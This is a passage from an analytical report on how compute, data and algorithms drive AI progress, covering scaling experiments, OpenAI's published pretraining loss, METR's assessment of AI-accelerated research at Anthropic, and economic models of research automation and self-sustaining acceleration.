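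Friar's abandoned projects and the cut to Shazeer's team are more direct evidence than high rents that compute limits research, because a laboratory would pay high rents just to keep profitable customers. More compute would almost certainly have helped research in 2026, but these cases do not show how much.

### What if compute growth slows?

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tried to put a number on it. They use a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Two equations describe the growth:

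$$Y = F(AC) \qquad\qquad \frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

*Y* is the time horizon, *A* is algorithmic efficiency, *C* is training compute and *E* is the compute used for experiments. The left-hand equation makes the time horizon depend on effective compute. In the right-hand one, λ sets how much extra experiments speed up the discovery of better algorithms, and β sets how quickly further discoveries become harder. If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, algorithmic efficiency ends up growing at λ/β times that rate. Training and experimental compute have probably grown together, so the model reduces to one proportion:

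$$\text{growth rate of time horizon} = c \times \text{growth rate of research compute}$$

The constant *c* comes from OpenAI's history, in which compute and the time horizon grew at nearly the same rate. If compute growth halved, the time horizon would take 14 months to double instead of seven.

Whitfill and colleagues checked part of the model on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family contains models of several sizes trained with much the same methods. Within a family, the time horizon rose roughly as a power law of compute, but the gains shrank somewhat for the largest models. The same data imply that algorithms improved about 3.5-fold a year, though the 95% confidence interval runs from about twofold to 37-fold.

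The model's most important assumption is that algorithmic progress depends only on compute for experiments and is never limited by researchers, whether human or AI. Under this assumption, algorithmic progress slows when compute growth slows, and AI researchers cannot make up the difference by working harder on the same chips. Whitfill and colleagues admit that this assumption is contestable.

They then applied the model to OpenAI's spending plans, in which compute grows at about the old rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. In this projection, AI that completes month-long tasks with 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them takes place after the slowdown. If the shrinking gains in the largest models are real, even week-long tasks at 50% reliability are delayed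 by seven years instead of two.

If such a slowdown halved the growth rates of compute and algorithms in both countries, the nine-month lag expected from China's sevenfold compute deficit would roughly double, to about 17 months, because China would need twice as long to reach America's current level. A slowdown that affected only American companies would let China catch up.

The predicted delays cannot be tested yet because compute growth has not slowed. OpenAI's planned spending for 2026 would increase its compute about fourfold again, much as the forecast assumed. The model also implies that steady growth in compute brings steady progress, but progress sped up in 2026, partly because AI was doing more of the research. Anthropic said in its filing that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Anthropic's compute has probably grown faster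 than OpenAI's, which could explain some of Anthropic's acceleration without contradicting the model.

An appendix to the paper adds human researchers to the model, and halving compute growth then cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is this small only because OpenAI's staff is assumed to grow just 1.6-fold a year. By the appendix's estimates, labour makes up about two thirds of the input to algorithmic research and compute one third. With that staff growth, and with experimental compute growing fourfold a year, algorithmic efficiency would double yearly. If AI increased the effective number of researchers tenfold a year, efficiency would grow nearly sevenfold, and the slowdown in compute after 2028 would cause much shorter delays. The forecast of 2033 therefore depends on whether AI systems can find better algorithms without a matching increase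 in experiments.

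## Experiments on where algorithmic progress comes from

China's expected lag and the forecast of slower progress after 2028 both depend on how fast algorithms improve. Researchers can't observe that rate directly, so they estimate it by comparing the compute that methods from different years need to reach the same result, such as a certain loss or test score. These comparisons also count better training data as algorithmic progress.

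### Estimates from past models

The standard estimate of algorithmic progress used to be about threefold a year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analysed 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with known scores on the same few collections of text. It used the Chinchilla equation and assumed that each parameter and each token of data became more useful by a fixed percentage every year. In the best fit, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That interval matches the two- to sixfold yearly range that Bengio and colleagues cite. The NeurIPS version, however, gave a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, or between 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year.

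Extrapolated over 2014 to 2023, the central estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain, while physical compute grew about a millionfold. No comparison in the data showed a gain that large, and Ho and colleagues warned that some improvements might work only at large scale. The method also assumes that all laboratories have equally good algorithms at any one time, but those with better algorithms may also have more compute, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Epoch AI cites Parker Whitfill's critique that the estimated growth rate could be up to nine times too high.

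Comparing individual models can give absurd estimates of algorithmic progress. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and did about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to a 244-million-fold gain in a year.

A newer method tries to use many tests at once, because the best models soon get nearly everything right on any one of them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, the approach behind Epoch AI's capability index. Each model has a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and a model scores 50% when the two are equal. They then related capability to training compute:

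$$\text{capability} = k \ln F + b$$

*F* is the training compute, *k* is how much capability rises with compute, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. To estimate *k*, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, since the models within a family differ in size but share a training method. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, which gives a yearly efficiency gain of:

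$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

The result depends heavily on *k*, because the less capability compute adds, the more algorithms must have added. The Llama 2 models alone imply a fourfold gain, while the Llama 3.1 models imply a twentyfold gain. Estimates range from no progress to a fiftyfold gain. Epoch AI's best guess, which is meant to include post-training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

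### Old parts in a new model

All these estimates come from models that differ in many ways at once. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) instead ran experiments on small models. They began with a 3.6-million-parameter transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. They tested newer and older versions of five components and measured how much compute the model needed with each version to reach the same loss.

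| Component | What it does | Gain from the newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Activation function | Transforms numbers inside each layer | 1.17 times |
| Position encoding | Tells the model the order of the tokens | 1.44 times |
| Normalization | Keeps the numbers within a steady range | 1.87 times |
| Learning-rate schedule | Sets how fast the parameters change during training | less than 1.05 times |
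| Optimizer | Works out how each parameter should change | 1.67 times |

These gains are far too small to explain a 22,000-fold improvement, and they overlap. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer with old versions of the first four components. The separate gains multiply to 3.55, but the modern transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as the retro one. One possible reason is that an old part works worse among modern parts than it did in the model it came from.

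They then compared transformers with LSTMs, the older networks that transformers replaced. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary of it, whereas a transformer can refer back to each earlier token directly. They trained both kinds at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the transformers, and fitted a curve to the best results:

$$L - 1.9 = A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

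*L* is the loss, 1.9 is the estimated part of the loss that no model can remove, *C* is the training compute and *A* is a constant. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. By these figures, halving the removable part of the loss takes about 1,700 times as much compute with a modern transformer and 31,000 times as much with an LSTM. The retro transformer's exponent was 0.089, so the newer components had little effect on how well the model scaled.

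Because the exponents differ, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM depends on the amount of training compute. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to match a transformer trained with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 29 times as much to match one trained with about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The curves imply that every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4.

The second scale-dependent change was in how developers split compute between model size and data. Under the rule Kaplan and colleagues proposed in 2020, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model 5.4 times as large but train it on only 1.9 times as much text. The Chinchilla team found that both should grow about equally. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the benefit of this correction from the Chinchilla equation, without training models to measure it.

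They extrapolated all of this to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they took as the typical compute of notable models in 2023.

| Change | Extrapolated gain |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 times |
| From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 times |
| All changes that do not depend on scale | 2.6 times |
| Total | about 3,360 times |

The first two changes make up 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, the usual way to divide up gains that multiply. The scale-independent changes include a twofold gain from mixture-of-experts designs, an estimate Gundlach and colleagues took from other papers.

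### How far to trust the 88%

The scale-dependent share of the gains is more reliable than the total. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) quotes an earlier version of the ablation study, which put the total at 6,930-fold and the scale-dependent part at 2,700-fold. The total has since halved, but the scale-dependent share, measured on a log scale, has only moved from 89% to 88%. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction puts the total anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, but the same two changes still account for most of it.

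The LSTM experiments stopped at around 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 figures rely on extrapolating the curve by about five orders of magnitude. Researchers have also spent years learning to train large transformers and much less time on large LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might close some of the gap.

The 3.7-fold gain rests on the original Chinchilla values, which Besiroglu and colleagues found to be inaccurate. With their corrected values, the same calculation gives about 2.4-fold. The correction doesn't change the 88%, because Gundlach and colleagues derived the figure for early transformers by subtracting the benefit of Chinchilla's rule from a larger measured advantage. A smaller benefit from Chinchilla's rule therefore means a larger one from the transformer.

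The true share could be higher. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the benefit of mixture-of-experts also grew with compute, reaching sevenfold at 10²² FLOP in one and twentyfold at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other. These estimates differ widely, but both exceed the constant twofold gain in the ablation study.

The reconstructed total is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate. Better data could explain the difference, although Fogelson has said the paper does not claim that better data must be the explanation.

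### Better data or better models

Gundlach and colleagues did not experiment with training data, but their revised paper cites a September 2026 study by Patel and Han that did. Patel and Han took one published model recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models with all 49 combinations. They also tested how the gains changed with compute, using runs of 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Loss is not comparable between models trained on different text, so they compared the models' average scores on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice.

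At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from 2019 data to 2025 data increased efficiency 12.0-fold, and switching from GPT-2's recipe to OLMo 2's increased it 3.7-fold. The 2019 dataset contained about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 dataset was much larger, and its developers had trained a program to select the pages most likely to improve a model.

The two gains overlapped, as the components in the ablation study did. Multiplying them would give a 44-fold improvement, but the 2025 recipe and data together were only about 15 times as efficient as the 2019 pair. That is a 1.57-fold gain per year, well below the 2024 estimate of threefold.

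Grok 4 used about 50 million times as much compute as the largest of these runs. Careful filtering helps small models a lot because they have little capacity to spare for useless text. Large models can absorb more of it, and Forethought mentions a paper which found that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. Many improvements to models since 2019 were meant to keep large runs stable or to reduce the compute needed for long inputs, so they help little in small runs with short inputs. The advantage of data over model design could therefore be much smaller at the frontier than these results suggest, or even reversed.

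The choice of tests also affected the ranking. The Pile, which includes court opinions, patents and computer code, did worse than the older Reddit-based collection. Most of the tests ask questions in ordinary English, and specialised text may not help much with those. Harder tests of programming or mathematics might have favoured other data.

A comparison of training costs gives a similar result. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates that GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, while nanochat, a recent model that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests, cost $73. The essay's guess is that this 600-fold saving came from hardware that was 6 times cheaper, learning algorithms that were 5 times better, software that used the chips 2.5 times as efficiently, and data that was 8 times better. Excluding hardware, that guess implies a hundredfold gain in seven years,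 or about 1.9-fold a year.

The same essay suggests that Amodei's estimate of fourfold a year may count some progress twice. When a company adds chips, the chips often spend more time waiting for one another, and engineers then work to restore the old level of use. If the company counts the new chips as more compute and the engineers' work as better algorithms, it counts part of the same improvement twice.

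### Dividing the credit

Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for everything left over once compute is accounted for. Scale dependence is a deeper problem, because some gains need both more compute and a better algorithm. Using the earlier version of the ablation study, Forethought compares a developer whose compute grew with the frontier from 2017 to 2025 with one that stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Efficiency rose 21,400-fold for the first and 155-fold for the second. This roughly 138-fold difference would have disappeared if the first developer's compute had not grown or if it had kept using LSTMs.

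The division of credit between compute and algorithms therefore depends partly on an accounting choice that cannot be settled from the data. In the 2024 estimate, effective compute grew about 22-billion-fold from 2014 to 2023, and physical compute accounted for 58% of that growth on a logarithmic scale. If 88% of the algorithmic gain depended on scale, crediting that part to compute would raise compute's share to 95%, while crediting it to the researchers who invented the transformer would leave the share at 58%.

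The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, a developer trains the same mixture-of-experts transformer every year with more compute. Its efficiency rises 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer. The formula for effective compute therefore works well over small changes in compute but poorly over a decade.

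These experiments partly support the compute claim. If compute had stopped growing in 2017, much of what people later called algorithmic progress would not have happened. They also suggest that a shortage of compute makes good ideas harder to recognise. Forethought estimates that Kaplan's and Chinchilla's scaling rules perform about equally at around 10²⁰ FLOP, so a laboratory limited to runs of that size would have had no reason to switch to Chinchilla's.

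The ablation study covers only pretraining innovations up to 2023. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models brought about a tenfold gain on some benchmarks. It also notes that capabilities improved over the following year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. Reinforcement learning may also depend on scale, since it needs a capable base model, but nobody has yet measured how much.

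### What a follower with fewer chips can use

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has helped developers with a lot of compute more than small ones. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, they estimate that a decade of better algorithms gave perhaps a twentyfold gain, less than the 32-fold gain expected from faster chips. That matters a great deal to a university but less to a Chinese laboratory such as DeepSeek, which already gets nearly all the benefit of the two big changes. Its V4-Pro used about 750 times the compute at which they estimate the transformer's advantage to be in the hundreds.

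A new scale-dependent method could still widen the gap for a while. Suppose it matches present methods at 10²⁵ FLOP and its advantage grows 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in compute. A leader training with 10²⁶ FLOP gets a 2.4-fold gain while a follower at 10²⁵ gets none, so the leader's advantage in effective compute rises from tenfold to 24-fold. If the method is public, the follower gets the same gain once it also trains with 10²⁶ FLOP. It therefore takes no longer to catch up, but it is further behind until it does.

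The follower's expected lag in months depends much more on the general rate of progress. The table assumes, as before, that compute grows fivefold a year in both countries and that both get every improvement immediately.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Lag with a sevenfold deficit | Lag with a tenfold deficit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57-fold (Patel and Han) | 11 months | 13 months |
| Threefold (2024 estimate) | 9 months | 10 months |
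| Sixfold (many benchmarks) | 7 months | 8 months |
| Tenfold (Epoch AI's best guess) | 6 months | 7 months |

If the fast estimates are right, China's chip shortage should produce a lag close to the six to seven months that Epoch AI measured on its cybersecurity index. If the slow estimates are right, Chinese models are much closer to the frontier than the shortage would imply, and distillation or some other advantage has to explain more of their performance. Scale dependence is a reason to doubt the fast estimates here, because they may include gains that the leaders got just by training larger transformers, and a follower that already uses transformers doesn't get those gains again.

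The slow estimates of algorithmic progress are also open to doubt, because copying a known capability is easier than reaching a new one. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell fiftyfold in about two years. But at the frontier, the paper attributed 80% to 90% of performance to training compute. It concluded that no company or country is likely to stay dominant without better access to compute.

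The frontier result depends partly on a doubtful figure. Mertens and colleagues put GPT-4.5's training compute at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times the largest run that Epoch AI lists. With an eighth of that amount, scaling would account for about a quarter less of the improvement in their equation, though it would still be the largest factor. They found a similar pattern when they excluded every model whose compute estimate came from the same source. Their analysis leaves out reasoning models, so the result may not hold for the models that compete at the frontier now.

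The same data do not show that DeepSeek's methods are unusually efficient. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, while their equation gives about 7 times for Alibaba's Qwen and 10 times for OpenAI. The margins of error are too wide to rank these three. The figure for Microsoft is about 60 times, but its small Phi models were trained on text written by other AI models, and the calculation leaves out the compute that went into those models. Epoch AI gives an older example of the same effect, in which a small model kept 97% of the capabilities of the model it learned from while using 3% of that model's training compute.

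Secrecy would reduce how much a follower can save by using other companies' methods and models. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how developers with little compute catch up, notes that their progress could slow substantially if the leaders kept their improvements secret. In that model they still catch up in the long run, as long as some progress is shared. But a country trying to build superintelligence first would care how long the delay lasted.

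A shortage of chips might also change which algorithms people look for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that past methods may have favoured large runs because developers expected to keep scaling up. If compute stayed limited, they might find methods that make better use of small runs, as some university laboratories do now. Chinese companies have had more reason than American ones to look for such methods, but nobody has shown that they have found algorithms whose advantage disappears when an American company uses them with more chips.

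## OpenAI's pretraining record and AI-assisted research in 2026

Outsiders estimate algorithmic progress from public test scores and small experiments because leading laboratories rarely disclose the results of their training runs. OpenAI made an exception on 22 November 2026, when its chief scientist published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026), although this gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". The loss had hardly moved for almost three years after GPT-4, then began to fall several times faster in early 2026. Chips, better methods and AI systems that do research could each have contributed, and whether compute is the binding constraint depends on how much each did.

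### Thirteen models and one set of code

OpenAI tested every model on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measure, which OpenAI calls log-perplexity. For each token in the sample, one takes the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and then averages the negative logarithms:

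$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i$$

*L* is the loss, *n* is the number of tokens and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gives to token *i*. Reversing the logarithm turns a loss back into a typical probability. The losses in the table come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
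| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

OpenAI published figures for 13 models. In METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the data, leaving out OpenAI's internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), other ways of fitting the trend give a speedup of four to ten times.

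Some of the bend could be a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens with GPT-4o and may not have corrected for it. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some progress before 2026, but it would not explain the fall since then. OpenAI also admits its sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord objected that recent models train on more code, which would inflate their results on a test made of code.

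Ivanov partly answers Ord in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. He measured the loss of 19 open-weight reasoning models on code, web pages and a mixture of other text, and the results barely depended on which text he used. Results for OpenAI's models could still depend more on the text, but a sevenfold change is probably too large to be only an artefact.

### Why scaling laws predict a slowdown

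Under the Chinchilla equation, each multiplication of effective compute removes a fixed percentage of the loss that a model can still remove. With the corrected values, and with compute divided in the best way between model size and data, the removable part shrinks as:

$$L - E \propto (\text{effective compute})^{-0.178}$$

Suppose the loss is 0.90, its floor *E* is 0.50, and effective compute grows 16-fold every year. The loss falls by 0.16 in the first year, 0.10 in the second and 0.06 in the third. Steady growth in compute therefore flattens the curve, so something else must explain a sevenfold steepening.

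The equation also gives the growth in effective compute that would match each of METR's two lines. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the loss floor for its code, so the table shows results for three possible values, each with a starting loss of 0.90.

| Assumed floor | Yearly growth that matches the pace before 2026 | Yearly growth that matches the pace since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1-fold | 2.9-fold |
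| 0.5 | 1.4-fold | 16-fold |
| 0.6 | 1.5-fold | about 60-fold |

With a floor of 0.5, the pace of 2026 is about what a lab would get from the usual fivefold growth in training compute and a threefold gain in efficiency. The earlier pace is strange because OpenAI's total compute was growing about fourfold a year through 2025, yet its base models improved as if their effective compute had grown by less than 50% a year. A floor of 0.6 would make the 2026 pace remarkable too, and the exponent comes from ordinary text, not code. But under all three assumptions, OpenAI's pretraining progress was unusually slow before 2026.

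OpenAI had been using its growing supply of chips mainly for experiments, reinforcement learning and serving users. It trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4.5, a large model from early 2025, had about the same loss as the much later GPT-5.5, so some of the progress in 2026 only recovered what a bigger model had already achieved. Larger models also became more practical to serve as racks of 72 linked Nvidia chips replaced eight-chip servers.

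If OpenAI's pretraining compute grew fourfold in 2026, a 16-fold gain in effective compute would require another factor of four from better algorithms and data. That is within the two- to sixfold yearly range that Bengio and colleagues cite. Better data could account for much of it, as it did in the small experiments in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026), though filtering may help large models less. To make some models cheaper to run, frontier developers now train them on up to 100 times the amount of text given by the Chinchilla ratio. Patel and Han did not test whether AI-written text can meet this demand.

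OpenAI's chart has dates on the horizontal axis, and Raschka would like to see it with training FLOP there instead. That would largely separate the explanations, because a model that reached a lower loss with the same FLOP must have had better algorithms or data.

### Delayed research and unused chips

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a page on the forum LessWrong, offers an explanation that needs no AI researchers at all. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw says that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining during those two years. Once its engineers had fixed the problem, they could apply two years of ordinary human research and use the chips that had accumulated in the meantime. Five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra, and outsiders usually estimate that the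 largest training runs take three or four, so there was time for at least one more large run.

gw calls this the null hypothesis to beat, and it does fit the calculation above, in which the slow years need more explaining than the fast one. It also predicts that the fall in loss will slow down again when the backlog is gone. Pachocki expects the opposite and thinks pretraining could see an avalanche of fundamental advances as soon as 2027, like the one in mathematics.

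The next few models may not show which forecast is right. OpenAI would need five to six months to get from a loss of 0.76 to between 0.68 and 0.70 at the straight-line pace, and six to nine months with a floor of 0.5 and effective compute growing 16-fold a year. A model that reached that range in mid-2027 would fit both forecasts unless OpenAI also disclosed how much compute it had used.

Anthropic's record is a useful comparison because the company did not have the same pause. Its chief science officer published its loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The curve runs from Claude 1 to Anthropic's latest internal models, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). The two companies use different text and units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's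 loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was fairly flat. This is what one would expect if most of OpenAI's sharp bend came from delayed work, though Anthropic's smaller bend, if it is real, needs another cause.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Pretraining loss covers only the first stage of training, so it misses gains from later stages. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on Epoch AI's capability index. That 22-point difference is more than a year of progress at the frontier's recent rate of 16.6 points a year, and much of it came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan likewise wrote that large-scale reinforcement learning had greatly raised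 Anthropic's capability scores but hardly changed its loss.

Ivanov estimated how much progress is possible without improvement in loss. Among the 19 open-weight models, capability at a fixed loss rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open-weight models overall. By this estimate, about half of recent progress came from something other than a better base model (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). The share could be different for the frontier companies, which spend far more on post-training.

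Conversely, loss can improve a lot without measured capability rising any faster. METR found no break in early 2026 in Epoch AI's index or in its own Capability Index, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) use in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. On 5 December, three METR researchers proposed an explanation in a short note, which Techkoll summarizes. Models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, the words they write while working on a problem. OpenAI's models may have improved mostly in that skill before 2026 and mostly in their base models since. Models can write at length in the tests behind both indices, so the indices would rise fairly steadily even while the loss curve bent. This explanation is a hypothesis, and METR reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual reports, but it shows why a sevenfold change in the slope of the loss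 does not mean that AI progressed seven times as fast.

In November 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist (2024) applied a similar idea to capability scores in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page begun in 2024. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did not speed up then, but roughly doubled in speed in late 2025. Many people attribute the later change to AI agents that help with research, although nobody had used that explanation for the earlier one, when agents were much weaker. nostalgebraist asks why large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic reached a year later, should not also explain its acceleration. On this view, each laboratory's progress doubles in speed once, and there is no reason to expect further doublings.

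Evidence from Epoch AI is consistent with that. Its researchers found that capabilities accelerated at about the time developers began to use more reinforcement learning and more inference compute. A fourth measure, based on a test called WeirdML, did not accelerate. The test allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on.

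Reinforcement learning does not lower pretraining loss, so it cannot have caused the bend in OpenAI's curve, and gw's explanation, a backlog of pretraining research at OpenAI, does not explain faster progress at Anthropic. Together, though, the two could account for most of what happened in 2026, even if AI did not speed up research.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence that AI did speed up research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff took no payment and spent eleven weeks on it, interviewing about 15 Anthropic employees and examining internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use.

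METR measured Anthropic's progress with the company's own version of Epoch AI's index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Different choices in the analysis give estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less to the tests than other companies do. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or near 3.

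METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is more confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic's compute was growing all along, and that growth may well account for much of the progress in both periods, but it doesn't account for the difference between them.

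Readers cannot check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The commenter dprkay (2026) redrew the public chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that the scores also fit a sudden jump with the larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. Two of the eleven Anthropic researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring as a major factor.

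METR and nostalgebraist disagree less than they seem to. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, which is when nostalgebraist thinks reinforcement learning took effect. They disagree about what has kept progress fast since then. Anthropic has probably sped up, perhaps by a factor of 1.5 to 2, but the 80% is a judgement by a few well-informed people and could easily be half that. METR saw enough to challenge Anthropic on one point, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) said that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

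### Research labour and compute as substitutes

If AI systems can do research, a laboratory can expand its research staff almost at will by running more copies. Whether progress then speeds up depends on how well extra researchers can make up for a fixed number of chips for experiments. Economists describe this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho} \qquad\qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

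*Y* is research output, *K* is compute for experiments, and *H* is research labour, human or artificial. The halves give both inputs equal weight. The elasticity σ measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like the baker's eggs and flour.

Suppose that *K* stays at 1 while *H* rises from 1 to 100. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1, and:

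$$Y = \frac{1}{\frac{0.5}{1} + \frac{0.5}{100}} = \frac{1}{0.505} \approx 1.98$$

With a hundred times as many researchers, output does not quite double. If σ is 1, the function becomes the square root of *K* × *H*, and the same increase raises output tenfold.

| Elasticity σ | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 100 times the labour | Limit with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
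| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | none |

Small differences in elasticity matter a great deal when it is near 1. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, a thousandfold increase in the research workforce speeds up progress 25-fold, which corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.96. With an elasticity of 0.5, the same increase would only double the speed.

METR's assessment is a weak test of these values. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, it has made Anthropic's research about 1.8 times as fast. With an elasticity of 0.5, that would take nine times the research labour, and almost no further speed-up would be possible because the limit is 2. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. That suggests a higher elasticity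 or a larger weight for labour. If labour's weight is two thirds, as Whitfill and colleagues estimated, the limit rises to 3. A speed-up of more than threefold, without faster growth in compute, would therefore be good evidence that AI researchers can replace a lot of chips, but METR's estimate is too low and too uncertain to show this.

The elasticity probably also depends on the kind of research. Patel and Han cite the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who noted that many past improvements in training data look like ones automated researchers could find by trial and error. They could train small models on different text and compare the results, which takes many experiments that each use little compute. Methods whose advantage appears only at large scale are harder to find this way, because each test needs a large run.

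Extra researchers can also make compute more valuable. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 0.5, doubling the chips raises output by 33% when the two are balanced. After a hundredfold increase in labour, the same doubling raises output by 98%, because labour is plentiful and chips have become the binding constraint. At an elasticity of 1, doubling the chips raises output by 41% in both cases.

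### A software-only intelligence explosion

Some researchers expect a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster even without more chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which a team led by Tom Cunningham of METR published in September 2026, works out the condition for a weaker version, a self-sustaining acceleration, where progress speeds up while human labour and compute stay constant.

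The model has two feedback loops. Better algorithms affect how hard it is to find the next improvement, usually by making it harder. They also make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems find more improvements. Progress speeds up by itself if the two loops together are strong enough:

$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

Each ε is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. *A* is algorithmic efficiency, *Ȧ* is the rate at which researchers improve it and *C* is AI capability. The term before the plus sign is the direct effect of existing algorithms on new discoveries, and the product after it is their indirect effect through AI capability.

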